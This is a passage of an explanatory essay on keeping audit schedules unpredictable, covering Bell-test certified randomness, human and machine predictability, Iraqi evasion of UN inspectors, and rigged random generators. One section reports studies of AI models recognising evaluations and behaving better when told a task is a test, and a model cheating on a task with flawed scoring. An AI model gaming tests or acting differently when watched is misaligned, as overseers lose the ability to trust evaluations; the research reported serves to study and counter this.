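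Simple quantum generators have the same problem. A typical one sends single photons at a half-silvered mirror and records whether each passes through or bounces off. Quantum theory gives no way to predict which, but the mirror may favour one path, and the detectors have blind periods and false counts. Andreas Wallraff of ETH Zurich, quoted in All About Industries' *Researchers Generate "Perfect" Random Numbers for the First Time*, says such generators are not entirely free of bias. *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers new guidance from the European standards body ETSI on testing and monitoring these devices and protecting them from failures and tampering.

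A buyer cannot tell a quantum generator from a fake by running statistical tests on its numbers. *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem* (Pironio, Acín and colleagues, 2009) describes a box that would pass any such test even though its maker generated the numbers in advance, stored them inside and kept a copy.

### A Bell test, step by step

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test whether measurement results could have existed before the measurement. The test uses entangled particles, which share a single quantum state even when they are far apart.

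1. A source sends one particle of an entangled pair to each of two stations, usually called Alice and Bob.
2. Each station picks one of two measurements at random. Alice's choice is x and Bob's is y, and each is 0 or 1.
3. Each station measures its particle and records a result, also 0 or 1. The strictest tests finish before a signal travelling at the speed of light could bring news of the other station's choice.
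4. After many runs, the experimenters compare the records and count how often the two results matched for each pair of choices.

The most common score is named CHSH after the four physicists who proposed it in 1969. For each pair of choices, let E be the fraction of runs in which the results match minus the fraction in which they differ. Then

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

A high score requires the results to match for the first three pairs of choices and differ when both choices are 1. Suppose each particle carries a fixed answer to each measurement. If Alice's answer to measurement 0 equals both of Bob's answers, and her answer to measurement 1 equals Bob's answer to measurement 0, then all four answers are the same, so the results also match when both choices are 1. Fixed answers can therefore satisfy at most three of the four conditions, so S is at most 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. Mixing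 different sets of fixed answers cannot raise the average above 2.

Entangled particles can reach a higher S. With the best choice of measurements, each of the four terms contributes √2/2 (about 0.71), so S reaches 2√2 (about 2.83), the maximum quantum theory allows.

Pironio and colleagues ran the test on two ytterbium ions in separate vacuum chambers about a metre apart. It took a month to collect 3,016 runs.

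| Choices (x, y) | Runs | Results matched | Contribution to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 752 | 78.2% | 0.564 |
| 0, 1 | 751 | 80.8% | 0.616 |
| 1, 0 | 707 | 81.2% | 0.624 |
| 1, 1 | 806 | 19.5% | 0.610 |
| Total | 3,016 | | 2.414 |

Devices with fixed answers would score this high by luck less than once in a thousand attempts.

### From the score to a limit on prediction

The score also limits how well anyone can predict the results. Pironio and colleagues proved that the min-entropy of one station's result is at least

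1 − log₂(1 + √(2 − S²/4)) bits per run.

At the classical limit, S = 2, the square root is 1 and the bound is 1 − log₂ 2 = 0 bits, so a predictor might know every result. At the quantum limit, S = 2√2, the square root is 0 and the bound is 1 bit, so even the best possible guess is right only half the time.

The bound holds regardless of the predictor's intelligence or computing power, even if it built the devices. The experimenters need not know how the devices work, because devices with answers fixed in advance could not reach the score. Physicists therefore call the method device-independent.

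A weaker version of the bound assumes only the no-signalling principle, which rules out sending messages faster than light, so it would hold even if quantum theory were wrong. The principle allows scores of up to 4, but runs with fixed results score at most 2. If a predictor knows the results of some runs and can only guess at the rest, a fraction of at least (S − 2)/2 must be unpredictable for the average score to be S. The predictor guesses half of those correctly, so its success rate is at most 3/2 − S/4.

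| Score S | Best guess, if quantum theory holds | Bits per run | Best guess, from no-signalling alone | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2.414 | 86.9% | 0.20 | 89.6% | 0.16 |
| 2.83 | 50% | 1 | 79.3% | 0.33 |

At 0.20 bits per run, the ion experiment's 3,016 runs should have produced about 600 bits. Pironio and colleagues certified only 42, with 99% confidence, because they could only estimate S from a sample. To allow for bad luck in that sample, they had to treat S as about 2.04.

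Photon experiments are much faster. *Device-independent Randomness Expansion with Entangled Photons* (2019) reports an experiment that used 953 million random bits to choose its measurements and produced 1.18 billion certified bits, a gain of 24%.

### CURBy, a public beacon

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) began offering random numbers from a Bell test as a public service in October 2023. NIST built the beacon with the University of Colorado and runs the physical experiment in Boulder.

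A laser pulse striking a crystal sometimes creates a pair of entangled photons. Optical fibres carry them to two stations about 110 metres apart. While they travel, a hardware generator at each station picks one of two polarization angles, and superconducting detectors then record whether a photon arrives. Light takes about 370 nanoseconds to cover 110 metres. According to Kavuri and colleagues, each station recorded even its slowest results about 30 to 50 nanoseconds before a signal carrying the other station's choice could have arrived.

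The equipment performs 250,000 trials a second, and only about 4% of them contain an entangled pair. On average it needs about 11 seconds, or 2.7 million trials, to accumulate 820 bits of certified min-entropy. This is only about 0.0003 bits per trial, but far faster than 42 bits in a month. Each run lasts a minute to be safe.

The raw results are far from evenly distributed, because most record no photon. A computer at the university therefore applies an extractor, a procedure that condenses a long, partly predictable string into a short, nearly uniform one. The output is a pulse of 512 bits. An inspector with an audit rate of 10% could use one pulse to make more than a thousand decisions about whether to audit.

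In its first 40 days, CURBy attempted 7,454 pulses and completed 7,434, a success rate of 99.7%. Most of the failures came from faulty timing software. CURBy averaged 186 pulses a day, and a typical pulse took four or five minutes. The service stopped for about seven hours each day to re-cool its detectors.

Kavuri and colleagues bound the error at 2^−64, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. The error is the probability that a run passes its checks multiplied by how far the output of a passing run differs from perfectly uniform bits. If the equipment were so poor that only one run in 2^32 passed, the output of that run could differ from uniform by as much as 2^−32, which would still be negligible for audits.

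The Bell test shows that nobody could have known the raw results beforehand, but a dishonest operator could still throw those results away and publish numbers chosen earlier. CURBy deals with this through hash chains. Each record contains a hash of the previous record, so anyone who alters an old record must also rewrite every later one. Under CURBy's protocol, Twine, the records also contain hashes from chains that other parties run, which would expose the rewriting.

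The university publishes its method of analysis before NIST collects the data, and NIST posts a hash of the data before the extraction. The extractor also needs a random seed, which comes from a separate beacon called DRAND. The university commits to using a DRAND pulse that does not exist yet. Together, these steps prevent any single party from steering the result. Peter Brown, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), says an outsider would have to alter the measurement records and the hash chains at several sites at once to escape notice.

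CURBy's physical guarantee does not depend on the inspectee's computing power, but its audit trail does. An inspectee that could find two inputs with the same hash could swap one record for another. None of the December 2026 disclosures affects SHA3-512, the hash function CURBy uses. Two of its auxiliary chains sign their records with P-256, the elliptic curve that Valsorda suspects is broken, and the others use 4,096-bit RSA. Someone who broke those signatures could impersonate a participant, but the hashes would still reveal changes to old records.

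NIST lists random selection for audits among the uses of the CURBy beacon. Because the beacon publishes its numbers, it works only for draws made in public. An inspector who needs to keep a schedule secret would need a private version of the equipment.

### What the guarantee assumes

*Interplay between Quantumness, Randomness, and Selftesting* (2017) concludes that no experiment can certify randomness without reasonable assumptions about some of its parts.

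One assumption is that quantum theory is correct or, for the weaker bound, that nothing can send a signal faster than light. A far more capable mind might discover physics that humans have missed, but those discoveries would defeat the weaker bound only if they contradicted one of the best-tested principles in science.

The test also requires that the adversary neither fixed nor knew the measurement choices when it prepared the devices. Otherwise, it could program Alice's device to always answer 0 and Bob's to answer 1 only in the runs where both choices were going to be 1. The score would be 4, higher than any honest device could reach, and the adversary would know every result. It could also program the devices to produce a more believable score of 2.8. CURBy's analysis tolerates a bias in the choices of up to one part in a thousand.

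Finally, no information may leak from the laboratory to the inspectee. The guarantee in *Device-independent Randomness Expansion with Entangled Photons* applies to an adversary "isolated from the laboratory after the protocol starts". Once a detector has fired, the result is stored on a computer, and an inspectee with access to that computer can read it. CURBy's operators also have to trust the clocks that record the results, the generators that choose the measurements, and the distances between them, which they measured with a tape measure. Their proof covers adversaries who hold any amount of ordinary information about the devices, but not those who have stored quantum particles entangled with those devices.

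For an inspector, the leak is the most serious of these risks, because the inspected party could bribe a technician far more easily than it could send signals faster than light.

### Making good randomness from bad

Bell tests certify randomness but also need random choices as input, which makes them look circular. Colbeck and Renner (2011), in *Free randomness can be amplified*, showed that the input does not have to be perfectly random.

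Colbeck and Renner considered a source whose bits an adversary can partly predict. Given everything the adversary knows, including all earlier bits, the probability that the next bit is 1 lies between ½ − ε and ½ + ε. Computer scientists had already proved that no classical algorithm can turn one such source into even a single perfectly random bit. Colbeck and Renner proved that a quantum experiment can produce bits as close to perfectly random as one likes if ε is below about 0.086, which means the adversary can guess each input bit correctly up to about 58.6% of the time.

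The method gives each station many possible measurements instead of two. Doubling the number of measurements roughly halves how far the outcome can be from perfectly random. But each station then needs one more input bit to choose its measurement, which multiplies the adversary's advantage by ((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε))². Doubling helps as long as this factor is less than 2, which is true when ε is below 0.086.

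This result assumes that the particles behave as quantum theory predicts. If the experimenters must check this using the same imperfect bits, the limit falls to 0.058. Colbeck and Renner conjectured that other methods would work for any source that is not completely predictable.

Kulikov and colleagues carried out the first experiment of this kind, at ETH Zurich. They entangled two superconducting circuits 30 metres apart, cooled them to about 0.015 degrees above absolute zero, and ran 1.34 billion trials in about nine hours. The score was only 2.271, but the number of trials made up for it. The experiment produced 20.4 million random bits with an error of at most 10^−12, provided that the bias of the input source was no more than 0.75 percentage points. The source's maker puts its bias below 0.001 percentage points.

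Inspectors seldom need bits this good, though cryptographers do. A source with a bias of 0.75 points is about as biased as an average person's coin toss, which was good enough in the three-coin example. Raising the audit rate slightly compensates for a small, known bias and costs much less than two refrigerators and a 30-metre cryogenic link.

### What if everything is determined?

No Bell test can rule out superdeterminism, under which measurement results would exist in advance. Events in the distant past would have fixed both the experimenters' choices of what to measure and the results, in just the combination needed to match quantum theory's predictions.

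Experimenters can make this idea less plausible but cannot refute it. In 2018 Dominik Rauch and colleagues chose their measurements using light from distant quasars, so any common cause would have to lie at least 7.8 billion years in the past. Colbeck and Renner say that amplification doesn't close the loophole either and that they see no way to close it completely. Their result does shrink it, because physicists can now allow a weak connection between the choices and the particles instead of having to assume there is none.

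Superdeterminism would also undermine much more than random number generators. For example, Colbeck and Renner note that physicists believe all electrons have the same mass because the ones they happen to pick do, and that this reasoning fails if something arranged in advance which ones they would pick.

Even if superdeterminism were true, an inspectee could use it to predict the schedule only by finding the hidden causes, measuring them and calculating their effects before the audit, and nobody has suggested how to do this. A schedule that is already settled still deters an inspectee who cannot see it, as with the die under the cup.

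The same is true of other interpretations of quantum theory. In Bohmian mechanics, particles have definite positions and influence one another faster than light, but observers cannot learn those positions precisely enough to improve on the usual probabilities. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in some branch of reality. Heninger notes that even a superintelligence probably could not work out which branch it will find itself in.

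### Certified randomness from a quantum computer

A newer method needs only one quantum device, which can belong to somebody else. Scott Aaronson proposed it in 2018, and Minzhao Liu and colleagues demonstrated it in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025). They used the company Quantinuum's 56-qubit computer over the internet.

The client uses a small random seed to generate quantum circuits, which are lists of operations for the quantum computer to perform, and sends them as challenges. The computer has a few seconds to run each circuit and return the string of bits it measures. Each circuit makes some strings more likely than others, in a pattern that takes an ordinary computer a lot of work to calculate. The client later calculates the pattern for a sample of the circuits and checks whether the returned strings tend to be the likely ones. If they do, and they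 came back quickly, the client concludes that a quantum computer measured them. Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits of entropy this way.

This guarantee depends on how much the adversary can compute. The operator could secretly simulate the circuits on ordinary computers and choose the machine's answers by a fixed rule, so that anyone who knew the rule and the circuits could predict them. The proof covers only a restricted class of adversaries, who lack the computing power to do this in time. The client needs enough computing power to check the answers afterwards, and Liu and colleagues used several supercomputers for this, with a combined speed of 1.1 billion billion operations a second. An adversary would therefore need only a much faster machine than the client's or a better method.

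Faster ways to simulate quantum circuits do appear. In 2019 Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a similar task that its quantum processor had completed in minutes. By 2022, Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang had done it in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. Against a far more capable mind, this kind of certificate is weaker than a Bell test, because a faster simulation would defeat it, whereas no amount of calculation can raise the Bell test score of devices with fixed answers. The quantum computer's operator also sees the raw bits, so an inspector would have to trust the operator not to pass them on.

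## Could the inspectee read the choice from the inspector's behaviour?

Engineers at the University of Tokyo have built a robot hand that beats people at rock-paper-scissors every time. A high-speed camera watches the player's fingers, and the hand forms the winning shape within milliseconds of the system detecting the player's move. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Rock-Paper-Scissors Robot* (2019) was unimpressed because the machine merely tracks a decision the player made hundreds of milliseconds earlier. For the same reason, it would beat even a player who took every move from a certified quantum source of randomness, because the fingers reveal the move once they start to bend.

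Inspectors may spend days on preparations that other people can see, and a better source of randomness does not hide those preparations.

### From the draw to the gate

Suppose an inspector oversees 100 plants and draws one every Monday to visit on Thursday morning. The table shows one audit from the chosen plant's point of view, with illustrative figures.

| Step | Time before arrival | Who could notice | Chance of a visit, given what the step reveals |
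|---|---|---|---|
| A computer draws the plant | 3 days | Anyone with access to the computer | 1% for outsiders |
| Two chemists clear their diaries | Nearly 3 days | Colleagues, and anyone who asks the chemists for a meeting | 5% (one of 20 chemical plants) |
| The office books a hotel | 2 days | Hotel staff | 25% (one of four chemical plants near the town) |
| The office asks the plant for its records | 1 day | The plant | 100% |
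| The team phones ahead from the road | 1 hour | Anyone listening to the call | 100%, with the time of arrival |
| A guard checks passes at the gate | 10 minutes | Everyone on the site | 100% |

The other 99 plants can infer from the absence of these steps that they are safe, which does more damage. A manager with a friend at the only hotel in the area learns most weeks that nobody has booked a room. If every audit there requires a booking, the manager always has warning of an audit, which is enough to defeat deterrence.

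The warning is most useful for short violations. Let T be the shortest time between the first visible preparation and the team's arrival, and D the time the inspectee needs to carry out the violation and clear away the evidence. If D is less than T, the inspectee can start whenever it sees no preparations and will always finish in time. With two days' warning from the hotel, a plant can safely discharge waste into a river overnight, but it can't hide a production line that takes a month to dismantle. The Las Vegas restaurants likewise had time to remind staff to wash their hands but not to mend the plumbing.

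### How Iraq learned where inspectors were going

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq from 1991 to 1998 to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group questioned former officials about those years. Its findings appear in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), better known as the Duelfer report.

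In 1991 Iraq hardly needed spies, because inspectors often named a site 24 hours before going there, which gave officials time to take material away and bring it back afterwards. Iraqi intelligence also targeted nearly every step between the choice of a site and the inspectors' arrival. It tried to recruit inspectors, especially Americans, by promising them favourable business deals once they left the UN. It bugged hotel rooms and intercepted phone calls, and the officials who escorted inspection convoys carried radio interception equipment in their cars. Another agency, the Special Security Organization, helped plan the inspectors' flights and warned the government about them. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* adds that the spying extended to UNSCOM's field office in Bahrain and UN headquarters in New York.

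The last warning came from the security officer travelling with a team. When he learned the team's destination, he alerted the site in code by walkie-talkie, and an officer there could use any means to keep the inspectors out until the site was clean.

This worked best for things that people could carry. According to the Heritage Foundation, satellite intelligence showed officials moving forbidden items out of the back of a building while inspectors came in at the front. Even then it sometimes failed. In July 1998, inspectors found a document about the use of chemical munitions in the war with Iran at Iraq's air force headquarters, despite having waited outside for more than an hour. The head of Iraq's monitoring directorate blamed a brigadier he called lazy, and a court sent the brigadier to prison.

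A day's notice was enough to move a truckload of documents, but large weapons programmes were much harder to hide. UNMOVIC, the UN body that took over from UNSCOM, reports in its *Observations and Lessons Learned* that Iraq halted some secret missile projects once regular monitoring began, and did further banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UN inspectors were judging their own success, but the Iraq Survey Group's account supports them. It found that unexpectedly thorough inspections led Saddam Hussein to order the secret destruction of many undeclared weapons in July 1991, when inspectors were still giving a day's notice.

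When inspections resumed in 2002, Iraqi intelligence stopped intercepting radio messages from its escort cars because it was afraid of getting caught. Instead, it assigned up to five minders to each inspector.

### People are poor at choosing at random

If a person picks the audits, the inspectee may be able to predict them from past choices, without watching any preparations. When psychologists ask people to invent a sequence of coin tosses, most switch between heads and tails too often. A 1997 review by Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold put the typical rate of switching at about 60%, compared with 50% for a real coin. Someone who always guesses the opposite of the last toss will therefore be right about 60% of the time.

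Two engineers at Bell Labs built machines in the 1950s to exploit such habits. The machines played matching pennies, winning a round if they guessed which of two options the player would choose. David Hagelbarger's machine won about 53% of nearly 10,000 plays. Claude Shannon built a simpler one. According to Duane Bailey, Shannon thought people were a poor source of random behaviour. His machine sorted the player's situation into eight types, depending on whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched between them. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt both in software to check the claim that the simpler machine was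 better (*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, 2020).

Later programs have done better against people. Scott Aaronson wrote one that guessed which of two keys his students would press next, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time. He could not beat it himself, even though he knew exactly how it worked. Lei Wang and colleagues (2020) built a rock-paper-scissors program that runs several predictors at once, each based on a different number of past moves, and follows whichever has done best recently. It outscored more than 95% of the 52 people who played 300 rounds against it.

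Professionals with a lot at stake come closer to randomness. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) studied serves in ten major tennis matches. Servers won about the same share of points serving to the receiver's left as to the right, as game theory predicts, but they switched sides too often for their choices to be random. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later examined nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Win rates fitted the theory very closely for men and somewhat less closely for women, and higher-ranked players fitted it better. An inspector can likewise get the overall audit rate right but leave a pattern in the order of the audits.

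Tennis also shows that a player's body can give away an otherwise unpredictable choice. Andre Agassi says he learned to predict Boris Becker's serve from Becker's tongue, which pointed towards the side he was about to serve to. Agassi says the hard part was using this rarely enough that Becker would not notice. Nobody has independently confirmed the story, but an inspectee who could predict audits would have the same reason to use the predictions sparingly.

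Officials fall into patterns too. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. An inspector with a strong version of this habit might audit one day in five on average but never two days running, so the inspectee could safely break the rules the day after any audit.

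A capable predictor might not have to study a particular inspector for long. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. For people outside its training data, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with about 56% for the language model it was built from. The probability expected by chance varies with the number of options. Most of these people were also trying to choose well, not randomly, so the result is weak evidence about an inspector who is trying hard to be unpredictable. But it does suggest that a predictor can learn much of what it needs to know about one person from data on others.

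### An inspector that the inspectee can copy

The inspector might instead be an AI system, and the inspectee might have the same system. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a separate step then picks one. If that step always picks the most likely word, the same input leads to the same choice, unless small differences in how computers round numbers change the result. An inspectee with a copy of the model and its input can therefore run the copy to predict whom the inspector will audit. Picking words pseudo-randomly doesn't prevent this if the inspectee also has the seed.

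Randomness from outside the model protects the choice only to the extent that the model's probabilities are even. Suppose the inspector's model has to pick one of 20 sites "at random", and the inspectee runs its own copy of the model 1,000 times. If the copy picks site 7 in 400 of those runs, the inspectee still can't be sure of the next choice, but it knows that site 7 has about a 40% chance of an audit and the others about 3% each. Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3, when asked to invent coin tosses, showed nearly every human bias they tested for and often exaggerated it. Those models are now old. An AI inspector can avoid the problem by taking its choice directly from a physical source of randomness.

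The inspector could also keep part of its input secret, such as private notes about the sites. The notes then serve as a seed, and they protect the choice only while the inspectee cannot guess them.

More computation does not make an inspector permanently unpredictable. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard shows that, given a limit on computing time per symbol, some predictor can learn to predict every evader that keeps to the limit, and some evader can learn to avoid prediction by every predictor that keeps to it. He concludes that the two sides are in an arms race for computing resources. An AI inspector would probably lose that race to a far more capable inspectee, but it can avoid the race by using outside randomness.

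### Audits that look like audits

The best measurements of whether an inspectee can recognise an audit come from tests of AI models. Developers give a model staged opportunities to cheat or deceive and watch what it does. The results indicate how the model ordinarily behaves only if it behaves the same way when it suspects a test.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 records came from a test or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks in which the AI acted as an agent, using tools over many steps.

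*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 more recent models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. If the models' ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.89 corresponds to a signal that is right about 81% of the time. In the running example, such a signal roughly triples the audit rate needed for deterrence. Even that rate may be too low, since an inspectee with graded confidence could misbehave only when it was surest that it was not being audited.

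Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit for a different reason. They asked each model outright whether it was looking at a test, but a model at work might never raise the question. They also assumed the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Their examples of real use came from public sources that may not resemble any company's traffic.

Developers look for signs that a model recognises a test while taking it, and report them in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and, in 43% of the records, found evidence that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were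 32%, 35% and 36%. cheema objects that the card barely describes how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the card's other results.

Until recently, most evidence suggested that models rarely changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%, and another in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. Anthropic reported only "modest behavioral effects" for Claude Sonnet 5, although the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

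A small experiment from November 2026 suggests the opposite. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The statement cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers a single staged task. But the result is what one would expect from an inspectee that behaves better when it knows an inspector is watching.

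Developers have begun to discount their own tests because models may recognize them as tests. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison 2025). In another case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment for the same reason (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI warns readers in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to weigh the absence of observed failures against its findings on evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

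### Hiding the choice until it no longer matters

Letting a machine choose keeps human habits out of the choice, as long as people accept the result. If a manager redraws whenever the same plant comes up twice in a row, because it "doesn't look random", the plant's staff can again count on not being audited the day after an audit. Postponing inconvenient visits also makes audits predictable.

Shortening the time between the draw and the visit helps against every kind of leak, including those the inspector has not thought of. Suppose a team inspects one of ten plants each day. It sets out each morning with a sealed envelope naming that day's plant and opens it on the road. Each plant still has a 10% chance of a visit, but nobody can tell from the team's departure which plant it will visit, and the plant gets perhaps half an hour's warning instead of three days. For many years, Mexican customs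 went further and had arriving travellers press a button. A green light let them through and a red one meant a search, so nobody had time to act on the result.

With short notice, the team has to carry equipment for any of the ten plants and cannot study a plant's records beforehand. The team also cannot shorten the wait at the gate, which the inspected party controls. In Iraq, that wait alone could exceed an hour.

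Where preparations must stay visible, an inspector can send decoy signals, such as booking hotels for visits that will never happen, but these have limited effect. Suppose the inspector audits on 20% of days and books a hotel before every audit. Fake bookings on half of the other days reduce the share of days without a booking from 80% to 40%, but the inspectee still knows that no audit will happen on those days. To deter violations then, the inspector must carry out some audits without a booking. If a 10% chance of an audit is just enough to deter violations, the share of audits without a booking must be at least 44% if there are no decoys, or 22% if there are. Decoys also fail against an informant on the inspector's team, unless the people preparing a fake visit believe it is real.

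For AI models, the equivalent is to build tests from real work. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried a version that replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation. The original model's style still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test, so they recommend using conversations from the same family of models.

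Unlike factory inspectors, developers can alter the inspectee. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes how Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) changed a model's internal activity during a test so that it behaved more as it would in real use. This method requires full access to the model, and its success with one model on one set of tests is weak evidence that it would work on a more capable model.

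An inspector can check whether its behaviour gives away its choices by training the best predictive model it can on everything an outsider might see, then testing whether the model predicts audits better than the announced audit rate alone. If it does, information is leaking, but a negative result doesn't rule out a leak, because a more capable inspectee might still notice something the model missed. A Bell test can put a limit on how well anyone could have predicted a random draw, but nobody has a comparable proof for behavioural clues such as diaries, hotel bookings and the tone of a phone call.

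## Could the inspectee influence the source of randomness?

Influencing a source of randomness, unlike predicting one, may take no special intelligence. The inspectee may need only access to the right machine, and could tamper with it years before the audit. The risk exists even if the inspector alone runs the source and makes the draw.

The inspectee can bias the source of randomness or replace its output with a sequence the inspectee already knows. A crude bias shows up in the audit records. If an inspector means to audit 10% of periods but a biased source selects only 5%, a standard test on about 290 periods has a 95% chance of detecting the difference. A replaced sequence does not show up this way, because the inspector still audits 10% of periods on dates that look random.

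### The lottery's security director

Eddie Tipton was in charge of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, a non-profit body in Iowa that runs games for state lotteries. In 2005 or 2006 he added code to the random number generator that drew winning numbers. The generator worked normally unless the draw took place after 8 p.m. on 27 May, 23 November or 29 December, and that date was a Wednesday or Saturday. It then switched to an algorithm whose results Tipton could predict.

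In a game with two draws a week, this affected less than one draw a year on average. Anyone who tested the generator on another date would have found nothing wrong. According to an investigator's affidavit quoted by the ABA Journal, the code was installed on a Wisconsin machine after a security firm had audited the machine.

Tipton gave the numbers to his brother and friends. The Gazette reported from the courtroom that he admitted tampering with generators so that they could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas. A $14.3 million ticket for the Hot Lotto draw on 29 December 2010 exposed the scheme. Nobody claimed the prize for almost a year, then lawyers tried to collect it for a trust in Belize without naming the owner, which Iowa's rules forbid. In 2014 investigators released video of the man who had bought the ticket, and people who knew Tipton recognised his voice.

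Investigators later recovered the Wisconsin generator, re-ran the draw and got the same winning numbers. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned Tipton's first conviction because the investigation had taken too long, but he had already agreed to plead guilty to a wider charge (Fox Business, *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*). He was then sentenced to 25 years (FOX6, *Iowa computer programmer gets 25 years for lottery scam*).

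The association kept its draw computer off every network, in a locked glass-walled room that people could enter only in pairs and on camera. These precautions don't protect against code that is already in the machine. Tipton was caught because somebody had to collect the jackpot. An inspectee that rigged an audit draw wouldn't have to collect anything, because its reward is a day without an audit.

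### A standard generator with a possible back door

Dual_EC_DRBG is a pseudo-random generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardized in 2006. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2018) explains how someone who chose its constants could predict its output.

The generator uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the starting point and the result is supposed to be infeasible. Two points, P and Q, are public, and the generator's state is a secret number s. At each step:

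- the output is the x-coordinate of s·Q, without its first two bytes;
- the next state is the x-coordinate of s·P.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = d·Q. Then

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P,

and the x-coordinate of s·P is the next state. The holder of d takes one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing two bytes, multiplies each resulting point by d, and checks which candidate state fits the output that follows. From then on it can compute everything the generator will produce. To anyone without d, the output looks random.

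Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but the generator remained a standard. In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had built in the weakness on purpose. NIST (2014) immediately advised against using the generator and removed it from its draft guidance the following April. If P-256 is now broken, as Valsorda suspects, the danger is wider, because anyone with the attack could compute d from the public points.

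An audit schedule alone would reveal too little for the holder of d to predict the generator's output. The holder needs about 26 of the 32 bytes of an x-coordinate, and an audit decision reveals less than one bit on average. But computers often use one generator for several purposes, as the routers made by Juniper Networks did, so the holder may be able to get those bytes from its other output.

In 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to the software of its NetScreen routers, using its own Q. The routers used the generator both for secret keys and for nonces, random values that they sent openly when setting up a connection. The same release lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32, which was enough to expose the generator's state. A second generator, which Juniper said processed the output before anything used it, never ran. It shared a counter with the routine that called Dual_EC_DRBG, and that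 routine left the counter at 32, past the point where the second generator's loop stopped.

In 2012 somebody changed the Q in Juniper's source code, presumably to one whose d they knew. Juniper disclosed the change in December 2015 and said it had found the code in an internal review. Checkoway and colleagues then bought a router, installed their own Q and decrypted the router's connections.

Output with the new Q was indistinguishable from output with the old one, so no test of the output could have revealed the switch. The laboratory that certified the software had not noticed that the second generator never ran. Several experienced researchers also missed this, even though they knew the routine probably had a bug.

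### Why statistical tests cannot certify a source

Suppose an inspectee supplies a "random number generator" that runs AES under a key the inspectee chose. The output will pass every practical test, since failing one would amount to an attack on AES, but the inspectee knows every bit in advance. Testing the numbers can't detect this, because they are the same whoever holds the key.

Saarinen's *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* notes that standard ciphers pass these tests even with no secret seed. SP 800-22 is NIST's widely used set of 15 tests, published as *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), which states that no set of tests can "absolutely certify" a generator. Vendors and researchers continued to cite the results as evidence of security, and NIST (2022) decided to revise the document to reject that use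 explicitly.

The tests can also miss crude faults. Saarinen examined a reference generator in the NIST document that produces blocks of 512 bits. Its modulus makes the first bit of each block 0 about 84% of the time, which the tests apparently fail to detect. An inspector who audited whenever that bit was 1 would expect to audit half of all cases but would audit only about 16%. Riesinger and Fuß (2025), in *Testing the Tests*, found further errors in the document and its software, including imprecise probability constants.

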